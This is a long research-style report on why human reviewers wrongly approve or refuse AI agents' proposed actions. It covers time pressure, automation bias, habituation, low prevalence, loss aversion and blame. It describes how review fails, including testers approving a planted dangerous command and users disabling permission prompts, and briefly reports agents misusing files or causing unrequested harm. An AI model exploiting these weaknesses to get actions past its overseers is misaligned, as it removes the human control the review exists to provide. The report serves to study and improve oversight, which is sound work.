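A reviewer may start closer to approval after a long run of harmless proposals, or closer to refusal for fear of blame. The next table compares a neutral reviewer, who starts midway, with one who starts 0.25 nearer to approval, when v and s are both 1. The last two columns give the signal detection theory measures of discrimination and threshold.

| Starting point | Distance from the middle to each boundary | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
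|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 88% | 12% | 2.4 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 1.2 | 0 |
| Nearer approval | 1 | 94% | 21% | 2.3 | −0.35 |
| Nearer approval | 0.5 | 90% | 54% | 1.2 | −0.69 |

Haste halves both reviewers' ability to tell good actions from bad. The neutral reviewer's threshold stays at zero, but the other reviewer's bias towards approval doubles. When the boundaries are wide, the biased reviewer's head start of 0.25 towards approval is small, and the evidence usually has time to overcome it. When they are narrow, that reviewer starts only 0.25 from approval and 0.75 from a veto, and so approves more than half of the bad actions.

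If the hurried reviewer instead leaned towards refusal, they would veto 54% of good actions and approve only 10% of bad ones. So if a company's engineers refuse too much when rushed, the shortage of time may be exposing a reluctance they already had.

A lean toward approval can be justified. In this model, starting 0.25 nearer to approval is exactly right if 62% of proposals are good. The reviewer then makes the same share of errors overall as a neutral one would and, with narrow boundaries, decides about a quarter faster. The hurried engineer fell back on what was already known about cut-offs for the same reason. The lean becomes dangerous if the AI system's proposals get worse and the reviewer doesn't adjust it. If only 20% of proposals were good, a reviewer with this lean would decide wrongly in 18% of cases with wide boundaries and 46% with narrow ones. A neutral reviewer with narrow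 boundaries would be wrong in 27%.

### Whether haste makes people cautious

The model takes the lean as given. Experiments on gambling test whether haste itself changes how much risk people want to take.

In 1981, Hasida Ben Zur and Shlomo Breznitz reported that time pressure makes people cautious. Participants chose between gambles under three levels of time pressure. As the pressure increased, they favoured the gamble with the lower variance or the smaller possible loss.

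These gambles mixed gains with losses, so the result could reflect a dislike of variance in general or of losses in particular. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011), in *Tempus Fugit*, separated these explanations. They had 176 students in Amsterdam choose between pairs of gambles for real money. Some had four seconds per choice and others had a minute. The median choice took about 2.4 seconds with the short limit and just under 6 with the long one. Anyone who missed the limit on a choice received the worst payoff either gamble could produce.

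| Choice | What the table counts | Ample time | Four seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gamble over gains, or its average for certain | Took the certain gain | 74% | 72% |
| A gamble over losses, or its average for certain | Took the certain loss | 47% | 60% |
| A gamble with only gains, or a better one with a possible loss | Avoided the possible loss | 47% | 59% |
| A gamble with only losses, or a worse one with a possible gain | Took the chance of a gain | 28% | 47% |

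One choice of the third kind was between a gamble that paid either €2 or €4, worth €2.70 on average, and one with a 75% chance of winning €8 and a 25% chance of losing €6, worth €4.50 on average. One choice of the fourth kind was between a gamble that lost either €11 or €14 and one with a 15% chance of winning €8 and an 85% chance of losing €17, which was worse by €1.80 on average.

Time pressure did not change how people chose between gambles that involved only gains. When the gambles mixed gains and losses, hurried people more often chose the one with the better chance of avoiding a loss, even when it was worth less. Kocher and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry simplify the problem by looking at the chance of breaking even. The journal version of *Tempus fugit* added a second experiment and reported the same pattern.

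The same habit can lead a reviewer to wrongly veto a better gamble when the default offers only gains, and to wrongly approve a worse one when the default offers only losses. How someone describes the payment cut-off could therefore matter a great deal when the reviewer is in a hurry. Given the same evidence, an engineer who reads mainly about lost sales may refuse the cut-off, while one who reads that it is the last chance to escape the break-in unharmed may approve it.

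Kocher and colleagues also showed half of the students the average value of each gamble. This brought their mixed choices closer to the averages, which supports putting the expected value on an approval screen. But even among students who saw the averages, the share who took the worse gamble for the chance of a gain rose from 10% with ample time to 41% with four seconds.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results about losses. Wegier and Spaniol (2015) also found that time pressure made people less willing to gamble to avoid a loss when they read a description of the odds. When people learned the odds by experience, time pressure had no effect on their risk-taking. By contrast, experiments in three countries with more than 1,700 participants found that time pressure increased risk-taking over losses. It also reduced risk-taking over gains, though this result was weaker and less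 robust.

The different comparison groups may explain part of the disagreement. In the three-country experiments, the hurried participants had to answer within seven seconds, and the others had to wait at least seven or twenty seconds. Kocher and colleagues' unhurried students could answer whenever they liked. A forced wait may also change people's choices, so the difference between the groups in the three-country experiments may not be due to haste alone.

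A meta-analysis, *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, combined 213 effects from 83 papers and 65,574 people. In 61.5% of the effects, time pressure made people less willing to take risks, and in 38.5% it made them more willing. These percentages count only the direction of each effect, not its size. Risk-taking fell more when people read about a risk than when they had experienced it, and more when the outcomes were framed as losses. Both conditions often hold for an engineer reading a request to disconnect the payment servers.

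### Telling caution from carelessness

Time pressure can make people seem more or less willing to take risks when they are only choosing more randomly. Suppose an engineer with plenty of time picks the safer option in 80% of cases, but when rushed chooses at random between the two options in 40% of cases. The share of safe choices falls to 68%, and the engineer seems more willing to take risks. Another engineer who normally picked the safer option in 20% of cases would rise to 32% and seem more cautious. Random choice moves every share towards 50%, so its apparent effect depends on how often the person chose the safer option to begin with.

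Researchers can easily mistake random choices for risk-seeking. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), a meta-analysis of 30 studies, points out that most tests of risk-taking misclassify random choices in this way. In two studies that addressed this problem, people chose repeatedly between gambles, both with and without high time pressure, and took more risks under pressure. Separate statistical estimates of preference and consistency showed that time pressure had made their choices less consistent, but showed no systematic change in how much risk they wanted. Slightly more participants relied on simple rules under pressure.

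Noise can't explain all of Kocher and colleagues' results, however. The share of students who accepted a certain loss rose from 47% to 60%, and random choices can't push a share past 50%. Noise could explain the increase from 28% to 47% in the fourth row of the table only if about 86% of the hurried choices were random. At that rate, safe choices over gains would have fallen from 74% to about 53%, but they hardly changed. The hurried students seem to have followed a different rule fairly consistently.

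People who run out of time complicate the comparison further. Kocher and colleagues excluded from each measure anyone who missed a time limit on the choices used to calculate it. This removed four to eight students for most measures, but twenty for a list of seven choices with a 30-second limit. If people who decide slowly have different attitudes to risk from people who decide quickly, excluding them changes the average even if time pressure changed no one's choices. *Risk, time pressure and selection effects* separately analysed people who met the limit and people who missed it, and found that ignoring the difference would have led to a very different assessment of performance under time pressure. A company that studied only the requests its engineers answered in time could misjudge the effect of time pressure for the same reason.

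Haste doesn't reliably make people more cautious. There is better evidence that it makes their choices less accurate and less consistent. It does increase caution in some experiments, particularly when a description draws attention to a possible loss, but the same students who avoided losses when hurried also took bad gambles to escape them. A company therefore can't assume that a short deadline will make its reviewers err on the safe side.

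### Haste and AI advice

Unlike the gamblers, a reviewer of AI actions has the system's recommendation. If people rely on that recommendation more when they are rushed, time pressure should lead reviewers to approve more of the system's mistakes.

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI program's estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI program was real, not simulated, and made substantial errors on about half of the images.

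To isolate automation bias, the researchers counted the cases in which an expert was right without AI but switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the percentage of tumour cells that a common genetic test requires. This switch happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%. In another 29 cases, the AI led an expert to correct a mistake. The 7% understates how often experts followed wrong advice when they received it, because the 560 estimates include those where the AI was right.

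Automation bias occurred in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown. In those cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak, because with only 19 widely scattered cases in each condition, the difference of about 8 points has a standard error of about 6 and could easily be chance. The equal counts also don't rule out a moderate change in frequency.

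A clearer result is that, across all the images, the experts relied more on the AI under the countdown. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same experiment, modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. With the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Experts with more years of practice relied on the AI less.

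This shift may have been sensible. Without AI, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 13.6 points when they had time and 15.3 when they didn't. People who combine two independent estimates should give less weight to one that becomes less accurate. If 0.41 was the right weight for the AI without the countdown, the usual formula gives a weight of about 0.47 with it, almost exactly what the experts used. This assumes that the AI's errors were unrelated to the experts' and that the experts' weight was right without the countdown. With the AI's help, hurried experts were off by 12.2 points, less than when they worked alone with no time limit.

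Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found a larger effect. Participants recruited online used a set of logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. An AI gave the best answer 60% of the time, an acceptable second-best answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer the other 20%. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation with the question. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. In the main experiment, with 316 people, some had a timer showing a recommended 60 seconds per alien and others had no timer. In the scores below, the best answer earns 100 and the second-best earns 50.

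| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Followed flawed advice, no timer | Followed flawed advice, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66 | 51 | | |
| AI advice first | 77 | 74 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 | 76 | 36% | 44% |

When people saw the AI's advice before answering, time pressure clearly increased the share of flawed recommendations they followed. When they gave their own answer before seeing the advice, the increase was smaller and uncertain. The AI still offset most of the harm from time pressure, which lowered scores by 15 points without the AI and by only 3 with it. Relying on the AI more led people to accept more of its mistakes but also more of its correct answers, and it saved time.

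In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, the same people worked alternately with and without the timer, and they did not follow flawed advice significantly more often with it. After working under the timer, people kept up their fast pace when it was gone. Engineers who have spent a morning rushing through requests may likewise keep rushing when they have time to check.

### Why the experiments disagree

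Some researchers have found that haste reduces reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and others in which people answered a question, saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. Having less time to revise usually reduced reliance on the AI, while having less time to study the question before the first answer didn't consistently increase it.

The order of events could explain much of this conflict. In the drift diffusion model, whatever a person sees or decides first can set the starting point, and haste leaves less time to move away from it. A hurried person therefore tends to stay near the AI's recommendation if they see it first, or near their own answer if they have already given one. The pathologists fit the first case because they saw the AI's estimate with the image, two weeks after giving their own. No single experiment has tested this explanation across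 all these tasks, and the small increase among Swaroop and colleagues' participants who answered first doesn't fit it neatly. However, the timer had hurried those participants' first answers too, which gave them good reason to trust those answers less.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports a finding consistent with this account. Experts tended to follow the AI more when it agreed with their earlier mistake. The countdown increased reliance on the AI overall but weakened this tendency, so the hurried experts weren't simply sticking to their earlier opinions.

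Some of the disagreement comes from treating accuracy as a measure of reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rieger and Manzey as evidence that time pressure reduces reliance, but the main results in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) are about performance. Participants searched X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, either alone or with an automated aid. When the aid gave advice before the person looked, the shorter time reduced performance just as it did without an aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time reduced performance only for people without an aid. In both experiments, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone.

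That last result suggests that people often override good advice, and that time pressure can help by stopping them. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. In a simulated drone search for targets, time pressure also made people depend more on an automated aid, which improved results when the aid was reliable and worsened them when it wasn't.

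Whether greater reliance on the AI is harmful therefore depends on how good it is compared with a person in a hurry. In the alien task, the AI would have scored 70 alone and hurried people without it scored 51, so ignoring it would have been a worse mistake than relying on it too much. Greater reliance would be the worse mistake at a company whose AI system makes money-losing proposals.

The experiments that show the advice first match approvals most closely, because an engineer can't judge a proposal before seeing it. They suggest that a short deadline will make the engineer more likely to accept the AI system's view that the payment servers should go offline. The gambling experiments suggest that the prospect of lost sales could make a hurried engineer more likely to refuse. None of these experiments tested which effect is stronger. The company could test this by giving its engineers old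 proposals, some with a three-minute limit and some without, and comparing how many good and bad ones they approve.

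## Why reviewers approve actions they should stop

Reviewers also approve bad actions when nobody is hurrying them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which three-quarters of pilots followed an automated checklist's instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. Only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

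### Omission, commission and complacency

The pilots made an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong cue from an automated system. An error of omission means failing to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a pilot relying on the autopilot may not correct a drift in altitude that the altimeter plainly shows.

How an organisation arranges its reviews largely determines which kind of error its reviewers make. An engineer who wrongly lets the payment cut-off go ahead makes an error of commission under approval in advance, by approving it, and an error of omission under intervention by exception, by doing nothing. Errors of omission can also occur under approval in advance if an automatic filter decides what the engineer sees, because the engineer may take an empty queue to mean that nothing is wrong.

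Automation bias covers both errors of omission and errors of commission. Complacency, a closely related term, means that people notice fewer malfunctions when a system does a job than when they do it by hand. Jovchevski and colleagues report a study of 120 final-year medical students who used a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice from the system raised errors of omission by about a third and errors of commission by about two-thirds, compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

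People can follow bad AI advice even when the task is easy. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people sorted images by their proportions of dark and light cells, with help from a biased AI. They made almost no errors except on the one type of image where the AI misled them.

### Evidence ignored and evidence overridden

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting contrary evidence; in the strong form, the person has seen that evidence and follows the system anyway. Both forms require evidence that the person could reasonably have found and understood. Suppose a log file shows that the intruder is nowhere near the payment servers, but the engineer needs fifteen minutes to find it and has only three. If the engineer approves the cut-off, the problem is that the company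 allowed too little time, not automation bias.

In one experiment, people decided whether to cooperate with another player after seeing that player's record. Among those who judged the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated when an AI advised them to. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a system is excessive when it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, however unsure of themselves people are. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy, but accepts an AI's high-risk rating. Following a system against one's own judgement can be sensible if the system is usually right, but this officer has a specific reason to distrust the rating, because they know that the AI's training data contained few such applicants.

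The answer is convincing for the loan officer but less so for the other main example, the pathologists who dropped correct estimates after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Someone who gives an AI the right weight will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, so these cases alone don't show that the pathologists trusted the AI too much.

People can also check an AI's work and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The researchers had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants did some further checking in 65 of the 71 attempts at these two tasks with a recorded result, but fixed the defect in only 28.

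| What happened in the 43 failures | Number |
|---|---|
| The participant's checks produced no evidence of the defect | 34 |
| The checks revealed the defect, but the participant didn't notice | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not expose this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't rely on its engineers to say when they are unsure, or treat a record of checks as proof that anyone looked for the right thing.

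### Habituation and rare dangers

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening. An engineer who has approved two hundred harmless requests may stop reading new ones. One of 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Reviewers can get worse when the system performs well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put less effort into cases where the AI's prediction was confident. They still gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, so people who put in less effort don't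 always trust the AI too much.

A second problem is that bad proposals may be rare. In the low-prevalence effect, people searching for something miss it more often when it seldom appears. Signal detection theory suggests one cause, a change in the approval threshold. If q is the share of proposals that are bad, and a wrongful approval does k times as much harm as a wrongful veto, the best threshold is

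c = ln[kq/(1 − q)]/d′,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to a reviewer with a discrimination of 2.

| Bad proposals | Harm of a wrongful approval, relative to a wrongful veto | Best threshold (c) | Bad actions approved | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1% | Equal | −2.3 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 20 times | −0.8 | 42% | 4% |
| 1% | 100 times | 0 | 16% | 16% |

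When only one proposal in a hundred is bad and both errors do equal harm, a reviewer is right to let 90% of the bad ones through, because a stricter threshold would block too many good ones. The same leniency is a serious mistake if approving a bad proposal does 100 times as much harm as blocking a good one. A reviewer who becomes more lenient as bad proposals become rarer, without considering how much damage each one could do, will therefore approve far too many of them.

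The formula assumes that discrimination stays the same. It may well fall too, because a thorough search rarely finds anything and people stop bothering.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this problem with an AI agent. Anthropic, which sells the agent, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in an environment set up for the study, using a version of Claude Code that asked permission for its commands. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved because it never ran.

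The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier, the program that screens the agent's actions in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The testers also added very little to the classifier. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed. If both had screened every command and either could stop it, they would have blocked 89.6% instead of the classifier's 89%.

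The decline during a session fits habituation, but differences between reviewers could also explain part of it. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If the people who reached 50 prompts were mostly those who approved everything quickly, the figure late in the session would be lower even if nobody's attention had changed.

Other limits apply to the whole study. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose by approving a harmful command and may have guessed that the command couldn't hurt anyone. Engineers working on their own company's payment servers would probably be more careful.

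The post also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier wrongly blocked harmless commands. A program that blocked 89% of all commands at random would match the classifier's result. Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions among its own employees' commands, which is the closest available figure. If that rate also applied here, the classifier's discrimination would be about 3.9, which is excellent. For the testers, the closest figure is the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code users reject in ordinary use. If the testers refused 3% of harmless commands, their discrimination would be about 0.8 and their threshold about −1.5, which would make them poor judges and very lenient. These estimates combine different people and different commands, so they are only rough.

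Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. By comparison, people using Hossain and colleagues' basic screen approved 55% of unsafe requests, and Yan's participants who decided on every action approved 40%. People in those experiments saw bad requests often, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session that could run to more than 50 prompts. The low-prevalence effect would produce this pattern, but the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and screens.

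Detecting a clearly dangerous command is also easier than judging a high-variance action. Anthropic designed the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Such a classifier might well classify disconnecting the payment servers as destructive, even though the action is worth $100,000 on average.

### What a high approval rate can hide

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but the rate alone can't show that. Suppose 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous:

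| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 | 99% |
| Attentive but fussy | 100 of 100 | 200 of 9,900 | 97% |
| Refuses at random | 3 of 100 | 297 of 9,900 | 97% |

The reviewer who makes no mistakes has the highest approval rate. The fussy reviewer, who stops every dangerous command, has the same approval rate as the random reviewer, who stops almost none.

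Anthropic contrasts the 97% with how users respond to plans, in which Claude sets out how it intends to do a job. Users reject 39% of plans. This suggests that people do read some requests, but attention is not the only difference between plans and commands. A user can reject a safe plan because another approach would be better, whereas most commands are routine steps in a job the user has already agreed to.

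Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of inattention. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. Some reports involved both. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Public reports overrepresent disasters, so these figures can't show how often turning off the prompts leads to harm.

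The cost of inattention depends on the quality of the AI system's proposals. A careful review of the payment cut-off adds $97,000 per case. If the engineer examines only one request in seven and approves the rest unread, the review adds only about $14,000, but the company still makes money because the average cut-off is worth carrying out. If cut-offs instead lost $100,000 on average, the company would lose about $72,000 per case with the same engineer and make $97,000 with one who examined every request. A company may therefore not notice that its engineers have stopped reading requests until its AI system gets worse.

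### Who follows the AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. Most then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They did so 23% of the time. Among those advised by an AI, the estimated rate of changing answers was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

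Their measure can't fully support this conclusion, because it counts every change of answer. The advice was sometimes right, so a person who switched might have been correcting a mistake. It is more telling that people responded so little to the quality of the AI. Describing the AI as extensively tested, instead of still in testing, raised the rate of switching by less than 2 percentage points.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, measured mistakes directly. They gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI. The mark was always wrong. It should have been 8 in one version of the exercise and 2 in the other, and teachers could easily work this out from a list showing which of the five answers were correct.

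When teachers thought an overly harsh mark came from an AI, their own marks were an average of 1.58 points from the fair one, compared with 1.38 when they thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Megalokonomou told Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The study's evidence for this explanation is mixed, because teachers rated the human marker's ability higher in both versions.

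The result matters for severe actions like the payment cut-off. If people treat severity as a sign of competence, an engineer may question a drastic security measure less than a mild one. No one has tested this with AI agents, and marking an exercise is very different from responding to a break-in.

Being comfortable with technology doesn't seem to protect people. The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who rated their technological skills highly and a small effect on those who didn't, although the comparison between these groups is uncertain. Among the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many hidden defects people fixed, but skill in the programming language did. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%. There were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, so the exact figures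 mean little, but they suggest choosing reviewers who know the payment system over those who mainly know the AI.

### Remedies and their costs

Cognitive forcing measures make people think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by having them decide first. In the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, answering first cut the share of flawed recommendations that people followed under a timer by about a quarter. Their scores rose slightly, so they lost no more by refusing good advice than they gained by refusing bad advice. But many of Horowitz and Kahn's participants, who also answered first, still switched their answers to follow advice of unknown quality.

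Deciding first could also lead to worse decisions where the AI is better than the person. Agarwal and colleagues attribute people's weak response to AI predictions mostly to overconfidence in their own information, and committing to an answer might strengthen that confidence. An engineer also has to know what the AI system is proposing before judging it, so a workable version would show the proposed cut-off and the logs, ask the engineer to estimate the cut-off's value, and only then reveal the system's claimed gain and its arguments. This would take up part of the three minutes, but it would give the company the recorded estimate it needs to tell a conservative error from a mistake of judgement. Nobody appears to have tested this version.

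The evidence for forced pauses is weaker. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. But the longer time included fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that making people wait would help them find one. Someone who has stopped reading may simply wait until the button works.

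Pauses also lengthen the queue. In the earlier model, a reviewer who receives 80 requests an hour decides each one an average of 2.1 minutes after it arrives. A ten-second pause before every decision would raise that average to about 20 minutes, because the reviewer would be busy almost all the time. Pausing on only one request in ten would raise it to 2.4 minutes. A company that wants pauses should therefore reserve them for actions like the payment cut-off.

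The evidence on training is promising but indirect. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Their training in military decisions and AI may explain this, but people who choose a military academy and volunteer for a study may also differ from the public in other ways. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove the training made the difference.

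Feedback on real mistakes may help more than general instruction. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and the study didn't measure whether people also began to distrust correct code. Warning people that an AI can err has a smaller measured effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who were warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who weren't, but people who notice errors may not correct them.

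Reminders may also wear off quickly. After a task in which the agent's code visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. If one successful task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, an annual training day won't keep reviewers alert, and planted test cases would have to appear often.

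In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise their own fatigue, and adding friction at important decisions. Rotation is a sensible idea because reviewers in Anthropic's study caught more early in a session than later, but no experiment has shown that a break restores their attention.

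Another approach is to ask people less often. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them at the end of the job. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as with ordinary permission prompts, and interrupted the user less. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the system held the changes for the user to review, but the tests didn't measure how well people would review them. The method also works only for actions that a computer can hold back or reverse. If an action takes payment servers offline, for example, customers immediately lose the ability to pay.

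## Why reviewers refuse actions they should approve

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the volunteers who let many unsafe requests through also refused some legitimate ones. Some wrongful vetoes are mistakes about what an action is worth. Others come from habits and rules that raise the approval threshold, so a reviewer may refuse an action even after estimating its value correctly. These causes are easy to confuse because they all produce a veto, but a remedy for one may not fix another.

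### Weighing losses more heavily than gains

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied it alongside prospect theory, their model of how people choose between risks. In the running example, good results add $253,000 to the average value of the payment cut-off and bad results subtract $153,000, which leaves $100,000. An engineer who counts losses double gets −$53,000 instead and refuses the cut-off.

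Any weight on losses above about 1.65 leads to the same refusal. The reviewer would still approve the purchase of extra servers, which is also worth $100,000 on average but has a standard deviation of only $50,000, at a weight of 200. Loss aversion can therefore block a high-variance action while hardly affecting a predictable one with the same expected value.

Loss aversion also reduces the value of review more when the engineer knows less. After reading the logs, the careful engineer is still unsure what the cut-off is worth, and the hurried one is much less sure. If both weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, the careful engineer approves once the revised estimate exceeds about $98,000, while the hurried one needs about $131,000. The careful engineer's review is then worth $6,000 less per case than with a threshold of zero, and the hurried engineer's is worth $21,000 less. As a result,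 the hurried engineer's review is worth only about $4,000 more per case than letting the AI system act without review.

### Harm from acting and harm from doing nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to treat harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by doing nothing. In experiments Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron published in 1990, people were reluctant to vaccinate a child when the vaccine could kill, even if the disease was more likely to.

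Omission bias can lead to refusals that loss aversion doesn't explain. Suppose again that the default will cost a firm $900,000 and the action will cost it $500,000. A reviewer who sees both as losses should choose the smaller one, however much they dislike losing. A reviewer with omission bias may still refuse, because they would be causing the $500,000 loss and only allowing the $900,000 one. They will refuse if they weigh harm they cause more than 1.8 times as heavily as harm they allow.

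Omission bias favours the veto when actions need approval in advance, but it favours letting the action through when reviewers intervene only by exception. A company that changed only its timeout rule might therefore replace wrongful vetoes with wrongful approvals. This prediction follows from the definition of omission bias, but the vaccine experiments didn't test it.

### Fear of blame

Some reviewers refuse because of what other people will think. If the engineer approves the cut-off and it goes wrong, customers can't pay and everyone knows who agreed to it. If the engineer refuses a cut-off that would have helped, nobody sees the missed gain. *Do football teams punt too much?* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes the same point about American football coaches, who are easy to blame when a bold play fails but not when a cautious one gives up a gain nobody sees.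 According to the post, a coach wants to keep the job, whereas a star player gains more from success.

The engineer's personal calculation can differ greatly from the company's. With a 42% chance of a bad result, the engineer can expect to benefit from approving only if the credit for a good result is worth at least 73% as much as the blame for a bad one. An engineer who refused on this basis alone would still refuse if every successful cut-off brought the company ten times as much money.

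Fear of blame makes reviewers more likely to refuse only while the harm that follows a refusal stays hidden or looks like somebody else's fault. If the intruder steals the card data ten minutes after the veto, people will see the veto as the mistake. An engineer who foresees this may approve too readily.

### Distrust of algorithms

A reviewer may also object to a proposal because it came from an AI. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) introduced the term "algorithm aversion". *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also describes a "softer" form, in which people prefer human judgement without clear evidence about which performs better. This preference isn't necessarily a mistake. If a company has no record of how its AI system's proposals turned out, it can't say that an engineer who distrusts them is wrong.

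People don't always distrust algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people used advice from an algorithm more than the same kind of advice from a person, although they gave too little weight to advice in general. Experience may explain part of the difference, because Dietvorst and colleagues found the aversion in people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes. Reviewers of an AI system that proposes high-variance actions will see many bad results, even if all its proposals are sensible. After five approved cut-offs, there is a 93% chance that the engineer has seen at least one do harm.

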